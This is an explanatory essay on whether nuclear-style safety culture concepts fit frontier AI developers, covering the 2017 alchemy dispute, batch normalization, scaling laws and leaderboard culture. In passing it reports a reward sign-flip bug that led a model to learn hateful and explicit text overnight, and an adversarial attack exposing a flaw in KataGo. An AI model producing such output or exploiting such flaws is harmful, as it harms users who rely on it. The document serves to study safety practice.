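# Machine Learning Research Culture and Safety Culture Models: What Carries Over to Frontier AI Developers

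## What safety culture models assume about an organization

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety relative to its other goals. The term came out of the nuclear industry after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and has since spread to aviation, health care and spaceflight. In the last few years, AI policy researchers have begun to call for safety culture at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

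Proposals for assessing AI developers' safety culture are already fairly concrete. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that auditors examine a developer's safety culture, much as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows a scale from safety engineering for the same purpose, ranging from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial to "generative" ones that look for problems before they occur. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives companies percentage scores for risk culture. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, includes safety culture and near-miss reporting among the things researchers hope to carry over from nuclear power.

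The engineers and sociologists who developed safety culture models mostly had operators in mind, such as crews who run a power plant or manage airspace by procedure, using equipment that other people designed and that changes slowly. These models are now used to judge frontier AI developers, which is odd because those developers are in good part research organizations. Their staff try things, keep what works, and learn what an AI model can do largely by testing it after it is built.

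### The term and its definition

The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test, not during the routine work that people usually associate with safety culture. The test procedure prescribed a power level of 700 megawatts. When the operators could not reach it, they changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead at 200 megawatts, with the reactor in a highly unstable state. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the accident to name the regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant.

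INSAG's second report on the Chernobyl accident, which the IAEA published in 1992, moved much of the blame from the crew to the reactor's design. In some conditions, inserting the control rods could raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. Engineers at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered this in 1983, but nobody corrected the flaw. The group concluded that safety culture had also been deficient among the designers and regulators.

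The definition of safety culture still in use comes from the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG's fourth report. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures a nuclear plant's safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". In this model, management provides a framework of policy, resources and clear duties, and individuals respond to it. Good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is nearly the same but replaces the reference to nuclear plants with "protection and safety".

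That change made the definition general, but the document behind it was much less so. Its appendix contains 105 questions for organizations that operate reactors and eight for research organizations. The eight treat research as a source of results for someone else's safety analysis. They cover, for example, whether researchers know how analysts will use their data, state the limits of their findings, and report misuse. None concerns research that is itself the dangerous activity.

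### Seven concepts

The definition rests on several more specific ideas, and any test has to start with them. The strongest is that safety is the overriding priority. In INSAG's account, an operating organization tells its staff in writing that safety comes before production and project schedules where they conflict, and it does not reward output alone. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that only some organizations can easily put safety first. On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, getting planes up and down safely is nearly the whole job, and the crew can call off flying in bad weather without losing much. Most organizations exist for other purposes, such as selling products or pursuing scientific knowledge.

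A questioning attitude is a habit of individuals. Before a task that affects safety, workers ask what could go wrong, what the consequences would be, and whether they know enough to proceed. If something unexpected happens, they stop and think. INSAG criticized the Chernobyl crew for failing to do this.

Blame-free reporting means that people can admit mistakes without fearing for their position. The phrase is a slight overstatement, because INSAG kept disciplinary measures for gross negligence and repeated deficiency, and ruled out only sanctions that would encourage people to hide errors. Reporting systems also go unused for reasons other than fear, and Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions unclear interfaces and a lack of follow-up.

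People should also report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Learning from near misses is separate from reporting them, because an organization can collect reports diligently and still treat them as noise. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI organizations should expect near misses and rehearse how they would recognize them.

Advance hazard analysis is a structured search, before work starts, for ways a system could cause harm and ways to prevent them. Dobbe uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. Designers cannot control those conditions, but they can often keep the system out of the hazardous state. The analyst therefore turns each hazard into a constraint on design or operation. The analysis has to cover people,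 software and management as well as machinery. Dobbe's example is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. One possible constraint would limit the car's vision system to situations in which its errors cannot create a hazard.

In INSAG's version of independent oversight, large organizations have internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management, and a separate regulator has its own powers and funding. Before the explosion, the Chernobyl crew had brought the reactor into a state that no independent safety body had investigated.

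The remaining concept, deference to expertise, comes instead from research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest. The researchers who developed the idea studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. ISHN's *The pragmatic development of ongoing hazard analysis to reach high reliability goals* lists deference to expertise as one of five principles. The other four are constant worry about failure, distrust of simple explanations, close attention to daily operations, and the ability to recover when something goes wrong. Deference to expertise means that when trouble comes, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. This conflicts somewhat with INSAG's demand for strong lines of authority, and the two traditions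 have never fully merged.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recommend high-reliability principles and a questioning attitude to AI developers. They warn that these principles are not a panacea and that AI will need other practices too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) extends the same principles to researchers who study whether models are safe.

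### How a frontier model gets made

The work has four main stages. In pretraining, software adjusts a neural network's enormous number of numerical settings until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of writing and code. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks. Staff train it further on examples of good answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on problems whose solutions a program can check. During evaluation, staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do, including things it should not do, such as help with weapons, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. Release means opening the model to customers, to a chosen group,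 or to anyone who wants to download it. Often the developer's own staff have already been using the model in their work for some time before release, which is called internal deployment.

The stages overlap. Staff evaluate half-trained versions, return to post-training when they dislike the results, and begin the next model before releasing the current one. The most important point for safety culture is that developers learn much of how a model behaves only after training has begun. An engineer who designs a valve knows what it is for and roughly how it will behave, whereas a model's developers choose the data, network size and training method, then test the model to find out what it can do. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, performance on a particular task is hard to predict before training, and models have shown abilities that nobody had anticipated.

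### One shift, one week

In a nuclear plant run as INSAG recommends, the crew on a shift follow written procedures even when a quicker method is available. They keep complete log-books, know the plant's operating limits, and can list recent occasions when someone exceeded them. Before any unusual test, someone independent examines the plan.

For comparison, here is an invented but ordinary week of model training. The main pretraining run continues day and night while engineers monitor the model's prediction error. On Tuesday the error jumps, so an engineer reloads a copy of the model saved some hours earlier, skips some of the training data, and restarts the run. Another team is post-training several copies of an older version, each with a slightly different recipe, and will keep whichever scores best. On Friday someone notices that the best copy does something nobody trained it to do.

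Safety culture models assume that an organization's technology stays much the same from month to month, as a reactor's does. The high-reliability researchers Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, whom Dulac and colleagues quote at length, described organizations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and relatively stable technical processes. Dulac and colleagues add that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years. An AI model in training changes within days, because training is meant to change it. Its developers also have little theory to rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast reactors, which rest on well-understood principles, with AI systems whose inner workings remain a mystery to the people who build them.

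Safety culture models also assume that a plant's normal state is written down. An operating limit is a set value, so people can see, record and argue about departures from it. Even normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of such departures, presupposes an expected level of performance. Real plants don't always meet this assumption. Chernobyl had no rule against running continuously below 700 megawatts, but INSAG thought it should have had one, and the investigators could say afterwards what the limit should have been.

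Developers also have written limits of a sort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures in place that keep the risk acceptable. But to learn whether a model is near that limit, staff must first find out what it can do, using tests they are still devising. There may be no written norm for Friday's odd behavior, which could be a fault, a harmless quirk, or an interesting research result.

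Safety culture models also assume that an organization can list the ways its system might fail. Plant staff train on the errors people might commit in their area, and they consult safety analyses of equipment malfunctions. Schulman (2021) calls addressing the possibility of error a major organizing principle in the management of hazardous systems, and it is hard to organize around errors that nobody can name. AI developers do not have a complete list of the ways their systems can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite KataGo, a Go-playing program far stronger than ordinary human players, in which an adversarial attack exposed a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently.

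How much this matters is disputed. Dulac and colleagues argue that safety does not require a complete list of causes, because a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. This argument is strong when the harm itself is clear, as sinking is. But a developer who cannot yet say what a model can do may not know which harms to prepare for.

Learning from near misses also assumes that small events are frequent and resemble the large accident. A 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant showed major weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. The lesson still applied eleven years later because the design was still in use, but the Chernobyl staff had never learned of the accident's nature and causes. Training AI models produces many small mishaps. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one in which OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of a reward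 while tidying up code. A model meant to write uplifting text then spent the night learning to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The coding lesson is clear, but it is much harder to say whether the episode was a small version of some larger accident. The next model may also be built with a different method, so what was learned from this one may not apply.

The last assumption is that designers and operators are separate groups. INSAG put designers among the "supporting organizations", with formal channels for passing new safety information to operators. Dobbe describes one danger of this division, in which operators drift away from the designers' procedures, often for good reasons, until the two groups understand the same system differently. In the training week, the two roles were hardly separate. The engineer who restarted the run on Tuesday was operating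 the system and redesigning it in the same hour, and anyone applying a rule that design changes need separate review would have to decide whether the restart was operation or redesign.

### Whether the assumptions matter

Dulac and colleagues treat the space shuttle as the opposite of the organizations in the high-reliability studies. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, either alone or once a backup failed too. At any time it flew with more than 3,000 waivers, which permitted launch despite problems that engineers had not fully resolved. NASA could not wait for complete understanding before launching. *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (Boin and Schulman, 2008) went further and concluded that in human spaceflight NASA "has never been, nor could it be" a high-reliability organization. It proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization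 instead. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) adds that high-reliability theory confuses reliability with safety, because a system can cause an accident even when every part does exactly what its specification requires.

Kroll and colleagues think the worry about AI's novelty is mistaken. They argue that AI systems are not so new or so hard to assess, and that disasters come from rushed work, bad incentives and suppressed bad news, whatever the technology. They deliberately leave the stages of building an AI system unspecified because, they say, their analysis does not depend on them. Their main example is site reliability engineering, the discipline by which large internet companies keep their services running. Those services change all the time and fail in unexpected ways, yet they are very dependable, partly because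 management agrees in advance on how much failure it will tolerate and delays new features once a service exceeds that amount.

The example is a good one, but it does not settle the matter. The technology is unstable, but the normal state is not in doubt, because the service is either up or down and everyone can read the number. Kroll and colleagues themselves note that the discipline accepts "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety aims to avoid certain losses altogether. The example does show that an organization can meet one of the five assumptions without meeting another.

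The seven concepts do not all depend on the same assumptions. Near-miss learning needs small events that resemble large ones, and hazard analysis needs some prior idea of what harm would look like. Deference to expertise assumes that someone is an expert. Dobbe believes the AI field has yet to absorb most of what system safety can teach it, but still calls it naive to think the strategies apply straightforwardly. Determining which concepts still work in an organization where a given assumption fails requires looking at particular cases, starting with how machine learning researchers learn about the systems they build.

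## The 2017 "alchemy" dispute and how machine learning researchers come to know things

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had presented there ten years earlier. He said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected the next day, and Synced (2017), a trade publication, covered the dispute. The word was still in use seven years later, when a keynote at the same conference, Kolter's *Is this really science?* (2024), had the subtitle "A lukewarm defense of alchemy".

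INSAG's questioning attitude requires workers to ask before acting whether they know enough to proceed. In effect, Rahimi said that his colleagues usually didn't know enough, and LeCun said that they should proceed anyway.

### Rahimi's complaint and LeCun's reply

Rahimi complained that researchers had accumulated tricks that improved results without finding out why. He did not deny that the methods worked. Alchemy also worked up to a point, and *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the dispute, grants that alchemists made many practical discoveries.

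Much of the speech concerned gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a neural network. The computer works out how a small change in each of the network's numerical settings would affect its error, adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Rahimi showed cases where the procedure behaved erratically. In two of them, changing the order in which the computer added numbers could make training end at a very different point.

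He also thought the stakes had changed. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine." But the field was now building systems that govern health care and public debate, and he wanted those systems to be based on knowledge that people could verify.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and argued that it was wrong. He wrote that understanding and inventing new methods are both good, but that in the history of technology the invention has almost always come first. The telescope preceded optical theory, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the computer preceded computer science. He explained that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

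LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed. Researchers turned instead to methods they could prove theorems about, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

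This is a strong reply to anyone who wants theory first. But the airplane, which is also on LeCun's list of inventions, supports both sides. The Wright brothers had little aerodynamic theory, but in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of a long series of model wings because the published figures had proved unreliable. They ran controlled experiments before the theory existed, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht turned out to want.

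In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigor they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They objected to empiricism that had come to mean beating benchmarks, or "trying things until they work". They wanted more people to run simple experiments that explain puzzling results, though they were not asking anyone to slow down or invent less. They described "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. LeCun also wanted better understanding, so the two sides were closer than they appeared in the exchange. They still disagreed about whether a researcher with a working method is obliged to explain why it works.

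The addendum includes a small example of the habit it recommends, asking why something happens. One example in the speech was a training run that went wrong after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The run seemed mysteriously fragile until a colleague looked into it and found the cause with little effort. It used Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, which has a setting called β₂ that is usually 0.999. The new rounding changed β₂ to 1. Adam divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ at each step t, so it was dividing by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug and a weaker example than the other two.

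### Batch normalization

The speech also discussed batch normalization, one of the most successful tricks in the field. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in 2015. Training software feeds examples to a network in batches of, say, 32 or 256. For any one unit in the network, batch normalization takes the values x that the unit produces across the batch, subtracts their mean μ, and divides by their standard deviation:

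x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

σ² is the variance across the batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network then computes y = γx̂ + β, where γ and β are two more learned settings, so training can undo the normalization where that helps. With this addition, Ioffe and Szegedy got a leading image classifier to its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed a reason why normalization helps. The early layers of a network keep changing during training, so each later layer has to learn from inputs whose distribution keeps changing too. They named this problem internal covariate shift and put the term in the title of their paper. They thought normalization helps by holding the distributions steady.

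Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested that account in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). If steady distributions caused the benefit, disturbing them should remove it. The researchers trained a network with batch normalization and added random noise after the normalized layers, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. This network's distributions were less stable than those of a network without batch normalization, yet it trained better than that network and almost as well as the undisturbed version. The researchers also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changed once the layers before it had updated, and found that batch normalization often did not reduce it. They proposed instead that batch normalization smooths the relation between the network's settings and its error, so the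 direction gradient descent takes at one point stays good a little further on.

Researchers kept using batch normalization in the meantime, and they had no reason to stop. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists several goals a paper might have, including understanding through rigorous experiments and a working system with high predictive accuracy. Ioffe and Szegedy delivered the working system. Rahimi and Recht had meant to credit them by saying that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice", but Rahimi panicked on stage and dropped the sentence, which their addendum restores.

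Practitioners also learned where the technique fails without relying on the explanation. With very small batches, the mean and variance are poor estimates, and results get worse. Anyone can discover this by trying small batches, and for everyday use that knowledge is probably more useful than a theory. The wrong explanation becomes a risk when someone relies on it in a setting where nobody has tried the technique. An engineer who believed the 2015 account would have expected Santurkar's noise to ruin training.

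### Two laboratories

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) has the best vocabulary for describing a field that learns this way. An epistemic culture is the arrangements and habits by which a field comes to know what it knows. Knorr Cetina argued that different experimental sciences have different epistemic cultures. She and several fieldworkers spent years observing and interviewing scientists in experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and in a molecular biology group that began in Heidelberg and continued at a Max Planck Institute.

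The physicists rarely encountered the things they studied. The CERN experiment UA2 was approved in 1978 and ran until 1991, but between 1987 and 1990 it took data in only four periods of about four months each. Knorr Cetina reports in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, a 1995 chapter that preceded the book, that the physicists spent more time designing, installing and understanding their equipment than on anything involving data. They had good reason to, because in the search for the top quark they expected about 40 real events among six million candidates that had passed a first selection. The rest were background or products of the detector's quirks.

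So the physicists studied the detector's quirks. They told Knorr Cetina that a raw measurement did not count as a result. One correction was for acceptance, the number of events the detector observes divided by the number that occur. A detector that catches 60 of every 100 events has an acceptance of 0.6, so a count of 30 implies about 50 real events. In one analysis, Knorr Cetina counted up to nine such corrections for identifying a single particle. When the physicists refined an analysis, the list of error terms tended to get longer, because they had found more sources of error.

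Knorr Cetina calls what the physicists accumulated negative knowledge. *Particle Physics and Negative Knowledge* (2015), which reproduces the relevant pages of her book, defines this as knowledge of the limits of knowing, of the mistakes people make in trying to know, and of whatever interferes, and distinguishes it from ignorance. One physicist described a systematic error as "just a way to measure our ignorance". In early 1991 the physicists had about 45 competing sets of assumptions about how matter is distributed inside a proton and could not tell which was right. They preferred to run their calculations with all of them and report the spread in the results as an uncertainty.

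When a reaction failed, the molecular biologists, by contrast, tried several variations of the procedure and kept whichever one worked, without first investigating why it had failed. Knorr Cetina calls this blind variation, by analogy with evolution, where mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs and the environment selects among them.

Knorr Cetina rejects the idea that the physicists are better scientists than the molecular biologists. In his 2001 review of the book, reproduced on the same page, Stephen Cutcliffe calls the physicists' way of investigating problems the more "scientific" one, though he puts the word in quotation marks. But molecular biology had been very successful for decades, and its practitioners had arguments for working as they did. Attempts to understand an organism about which little is known soon reach a limit. The biologists' tools were themselves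 largely the machinery of living cells, so attempts to understand the tools reached the same limit. And if a piece of engineered DNA makes the wrong protein, biologists can't apply a correction factor afterwards. They have to rebuild the DNA until it works.

### Which laboratory machine learning resembles

Rahimi and Recht's description of their own field closely matches the biologists' account of variation and selection, including how organism and environment adapt to each other. Researchers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so the designs that survive are those that suit gradient descent. A faster training method can then give worse results on new data, because nobody selected the designs to suit that method.

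The following studies of machine learning practice point the same way, though none matches Knorr Cetina's years of observation. Berman (2023), in *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures*, analyzed 21,555 questions about machine learning and computational notebooks from Stack Exchange's help forums for programmers. A notebook lets the user run a few lines of code, see the output directly underneath, then change the lines and run them again. Berman sorted the questions by topic with a statistical model and read a small number closely. People used notebooks mainly to prepare data and to train and evaluate models, but also to learn the craft. Berman worries that the tools hide important parts of the work, such as where training data came from. He also cites an earlier study by Adam Rule and colleagues, who found that data scientists used notebooks more for exploring data than for explaining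 what they had done. Notebooks are therefore very well suited to blind variation. However, people post on help forums when they are stuck, so their questions are weaker evidence of how they work when things go well.

Interviews give some idea of why researchers do not pursue some questions. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who develop methods against algorithmic bias, most of them partners in one EU-funded project. Critics had been urging such researchers to take social context more seriously, and they did so to some extent, but proposals, staffing, publications, access to data and lack of time held them back. Fahimi and colleagues borrow the sociologist Joan Fujimura's idea that a problem becomes "doable" only when the experiment, the laboratory and the outside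 world of funders and journals are aligned. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation based on 12 interviews in universities and companies, examines the growing role of industry in the research, which is a large part of that outside world.

Fahimi and colleagues' interviews were about fairness, so applying their findings to failed training runs is an inference. If the inference holds, it poses a difficulty for safety culture models, which treat the questioning attitude as a habit of individuals. A researcher may wonder why a fix worked and still not investigate, because finding out would take three weeks and no one has asked for the answer.

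The resemblance to biology is imperfect. Biologists could say that their material was too obscure to investigate, but a neural network is software. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify it completely, so researchers can in principle copy it, rerun it and analyze it exactly. They still lack a way to make sense of what they see, but this did not stop Rahimi and Recht's colleague from finding the rounding bug, or Santurkar's group from designing its noise experiment.

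Biology and machine learning also differ in how variations are selected. A biologist's variations succeed or fail in a living cell, whereas machine learning researchers usually judge theirs by a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers wrote themselves to stand in for what they want. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues from the literature, without fieldwork, that a culture of treating benchmark performance as sufficient evidence still dominates the field, even in conference tracks devoted to applications. To the UA2 physicists at CERN, experimental data "mean nothing by themselves", but in machine learning a benchmark score is often treated as conclusive. Repeated selection by benchmark score will not remove a fault that the score does not register.

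Machine learning does have negative knowledge, and Nguyen's survey gives many examples. Image classifiers recognize cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they rely on the background. Changes to a picture that no person would notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Small changes in the choice of benchmark tasks can change how methods rank. But researchers mostly publish these findings in separate papers. Machine learning has no rule for publishing a score comparable to the one at UA2, where a physicist could not publish a mass without listing what might be wrong with it.

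### Scaling laws and interpretability

Since 2017 the field has made two serious attempts to become less alchemical. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a network's final error to the resources that go into training. In a simple form,

L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

where L is the error in predicting text, C is the amount of computation, and L₀, a and b are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the reducible part of the error, L − L₀, by about 11 percent. Nguyen notes that such laws have held across many orders of magnitude, though their exact form remains in dispute, and that they let a developer forecast the outcome of an expensive run before paying for it. Theoretical work on extremely wide networks has produced another useful prediction, of how the best size of training step changes as a model grows.

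With scaling laws, then, engineers do know something important before they start. But a scaling law describes a regularity without explaining it. It also predicts an average, while safety researchers worry about particular abilities, and a smooth forecast of L doesn't show whether the finished model can find a flaw in a bank's software. Nguyen adds that success has reduced the pressure to explain anything. When more data and computation reliably improve performance, a developer can buy improvement, whereas a search for explanations may produce nothing.

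Interpretability research, in which researchers try to trace a model's behavior to mechanisms inside it, is the closest thing machine learning has to the physicists' study of their detector. Nguyen credits it with practical uses, such as steering a model's behavior and diagnosing false statements and coding errors. He is doubtful about how much it has explained. Several explanations often fit the same behavior, and researchers propose many of them after the fact without having predicted anything. Scientists in mature fields can usually assign a question to a level, such as the atom or the cell. In a neural network, it is often unclear whether a behavior comes from individual units, the interaction of layers, the training data or the training procedure. Nguyen allows that some networks may have no description short enough for a person to understand.

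On this evidence, the field has become more predictive since the alchemy speech and, in some areas, somewhat more explanatory. It still works mostly by exploration, and the same habits are spreading to other fields. *From inference to prediction* (2026) tracked methods across scientific publishing and found that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than overall output in all four broad domains it covered, while standard regression techniques have stagnated or lost ground. It warns that a discipline can keep the form of its validation culture after the substance has changed. Publication counts can't show that this has happened in any given laboratory, but it could happen to a safety review if reviewers accepted test scores where they used to expect reasons.

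### Reliability without explanation

There is a reasonable case that none of this is a problem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Nguyen cites medicine as a field that gets reliable outcomes from mechanisms it only partly understands. He uses the term "operational rigor" for the testing, monitoring and robust design that make this possible. In established engineering, operational rigor supports theory, but in AI, he writes, "it substitutes for it". Similarly, users of batch normalization relied for three years on what seems to have been the wrong explanation of why it works, and their networks still trained well.

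The argument depends on conditions that aspirin meets and a frontier model may not. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, so experience with it accumulates. A bad reaction is visible and limited to one patient, and doctors can learn from it before many others are harmed. With a new model, some of the experience gained from earlier models no longer applies. Nguyen also points out that no universally robust test can determine when an input lies outside the range of a model's training data, so a developer may not know when past performance is no longer a guide.

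As LeCun noted, engineers built the steam engine before they had thermodynamics, but boilers then kept exploding and killing people for much of the nineteenth century. Safety valves, inspection and pressure tests eventually made them much safer, which is some evidence that engineers can make a technology reliable without deep theory. But that progress relied on trial and error, which works only if someone is left to try again after each error. Society could learn from boiler explosions because each one destroyed no more than a mill or a ship.

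Good performance in ordinary use is also weak evidence that a system can withstand deliberate attack, or that it is free of failures that don't affect its scores. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, written by a cryptography teacher, compares early cryptography, before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory, to alchemy. A cipher from that period could seem to work for years while an enemy read every message, since a successful eavesdropper has no reason to reveal it.

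Machine learning researchers therefore can't meet the strict demand to understand a system before running it, but particle physicists don't meet it either. The UA2 physicists ran their experiment without knowing which of 45 accounts of the proton was right. They could do so responsibly because they had worked out how much difference the choice would make. Answering INSAG's own question, whether one knows enough to proceed, requires something similar. A developer can try to answer it by asking where anyone has tested the model, what the tests would miss, and how bad the result could be in the places nobody has looked. However, the spread among existing theories is informative only if the truth lies somewhere near them, and for an ability that no earlier model had, there may be no theories to compare.

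The questioning attitude carries over better, but with a change in timing. A reactor operator should stop when something unexpected happens, but a researcher who stopped at every surprise would never finish a training run, and the research is partly meant to produce surprises. Rahimi and Recht want researchers to ask themselves after a success, "does this explanation get to the bottom of the issue"? Live Science reports that Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed ways to act on this question, including removing the parts of a new method one at a time to see whether the rest still works. This takes few resources compared with a particle detector, but it uses time that a team could spend on another variant that might raise the score.

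## ImageNet and Chatbot Arena: leaderboards as the measure of progress

Machine learning researchers compare their methods in contests that nearly all work the same way. An organizer collects thousands of examples of a task with the right answers, releases most of them as a training set, and hides the answers to the rest, which form the test set. Each team trains a program on the released examples and runs it on the test set. A scoring rule turns the program's answers into one number, and a table called a leaderboard ranks the teams by that number. The best published number is called the state of the art, or SOTA.

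In ImageNet, the most famous of these contests, programs had to name the main object in a photograph. The training set had more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. The main score, top-5 error, was the share of test photographs for which none of a program's five guesses was right. The test answers had to stay hidden because a team that could study them might tune its program to those photographs, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well the program handled others.

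INSAG asks organizations to put safety ahead of production and not to reward output alone. The closest equivalent to production in machine learning research is a place on a leaderboard, and much of the reward for it comes from outside the laboratory.

### How the score came to count

The first shared test set was something of an accident. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace it to Bell Labs in the early 1960s, where two researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people handwrite the alphabet and the ten digits and put the results on punch cards. Other laboratories had been reporting success at reading handwriting, each on its own data. When Highleyman and Kamentsky ran one method with a published accuracy of 78.4 percent on their cards, it got 19.6 percent. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay the postage. He warned that the set was incomplete and only a temporary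 standard, but the researchers who adopted it soon forgot the warning.

Funders later made such tests central to the field. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs how this happened from 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers. Until the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few eminent AI researchers large grants with little oversight. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and according to one history, they judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. In 1985 program manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition instead. Whoever transcribed the most words correctly from an unfamiliar recording would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

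The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which works from statistical regularities in recorded speech. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won easily. Word accuracy was a crude measure that didn't account for meaning or grammar, but it settled the years-long argument over which approach worked better.

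Researchers resented the tests at first, and one compared taking them to being back in first grade. But the linguist Mark Liberman recalled that people who had objected to being graded by funders were soon grading themselves as often as they could (cited in Campolo 2025, *State-of-the-Art*). He likened the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive. According to Orr and Kang, researchers began running evaluations every hour, and some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money.

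The score also displaced other measures that researchers used to report. Koch and Peterson write that early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. A state-of-the-art result became nearly essential for publication at the main conferences, though it didn't guarantee acceptance. The tables left out data efficiency, although nobody had decided that it no longer mattered, and they have usually left out safety too.

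### ImageNet in 2012

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet contained little new theory. Its design was nearly that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had eight layers and 60 million parameters, up from three layers and 10,000 parameters. Its makers could train it because they used graphics chips and ImageNet was so large.

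A margin of almost 11 points was hard to dispute. In Koch and Peterson's count of papers from 14 leading venues, the number on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on competing methods stayed flat and so fell as a share of the growing field. A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were uniquely good at, and the networks' opacity made them harder to judge in any other way.

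In the alchemy dispute, LeCun complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for lack of mathematical guarantees. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift to the benchmarks of the late 1990s, on which rival methods looked stronger. Both accounts can be true, in which case the 2012 contest corrected a mistake that earlier benchmarks had helped to cause.

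Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied tens of thousands of papers in about 130 research communities, each working on one task. As Koch explains in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), they found that communities had concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets since 2015, and that many of these had been made for some other task. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. This is partly because of cost, and partly because a researcher who knows of a more suitable dataset may still need results on the famous one to be taken seriously. Koch stresses that the study measured a risk and did not show that any harm had followed.

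Orr and Kang give an example of what a winning score can fail to measure. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10 percent. A team did so in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the full system, because the gain did not justify the engineering work. By then Netflix was also streaming films and cared more about what people watched than how they would rate it.

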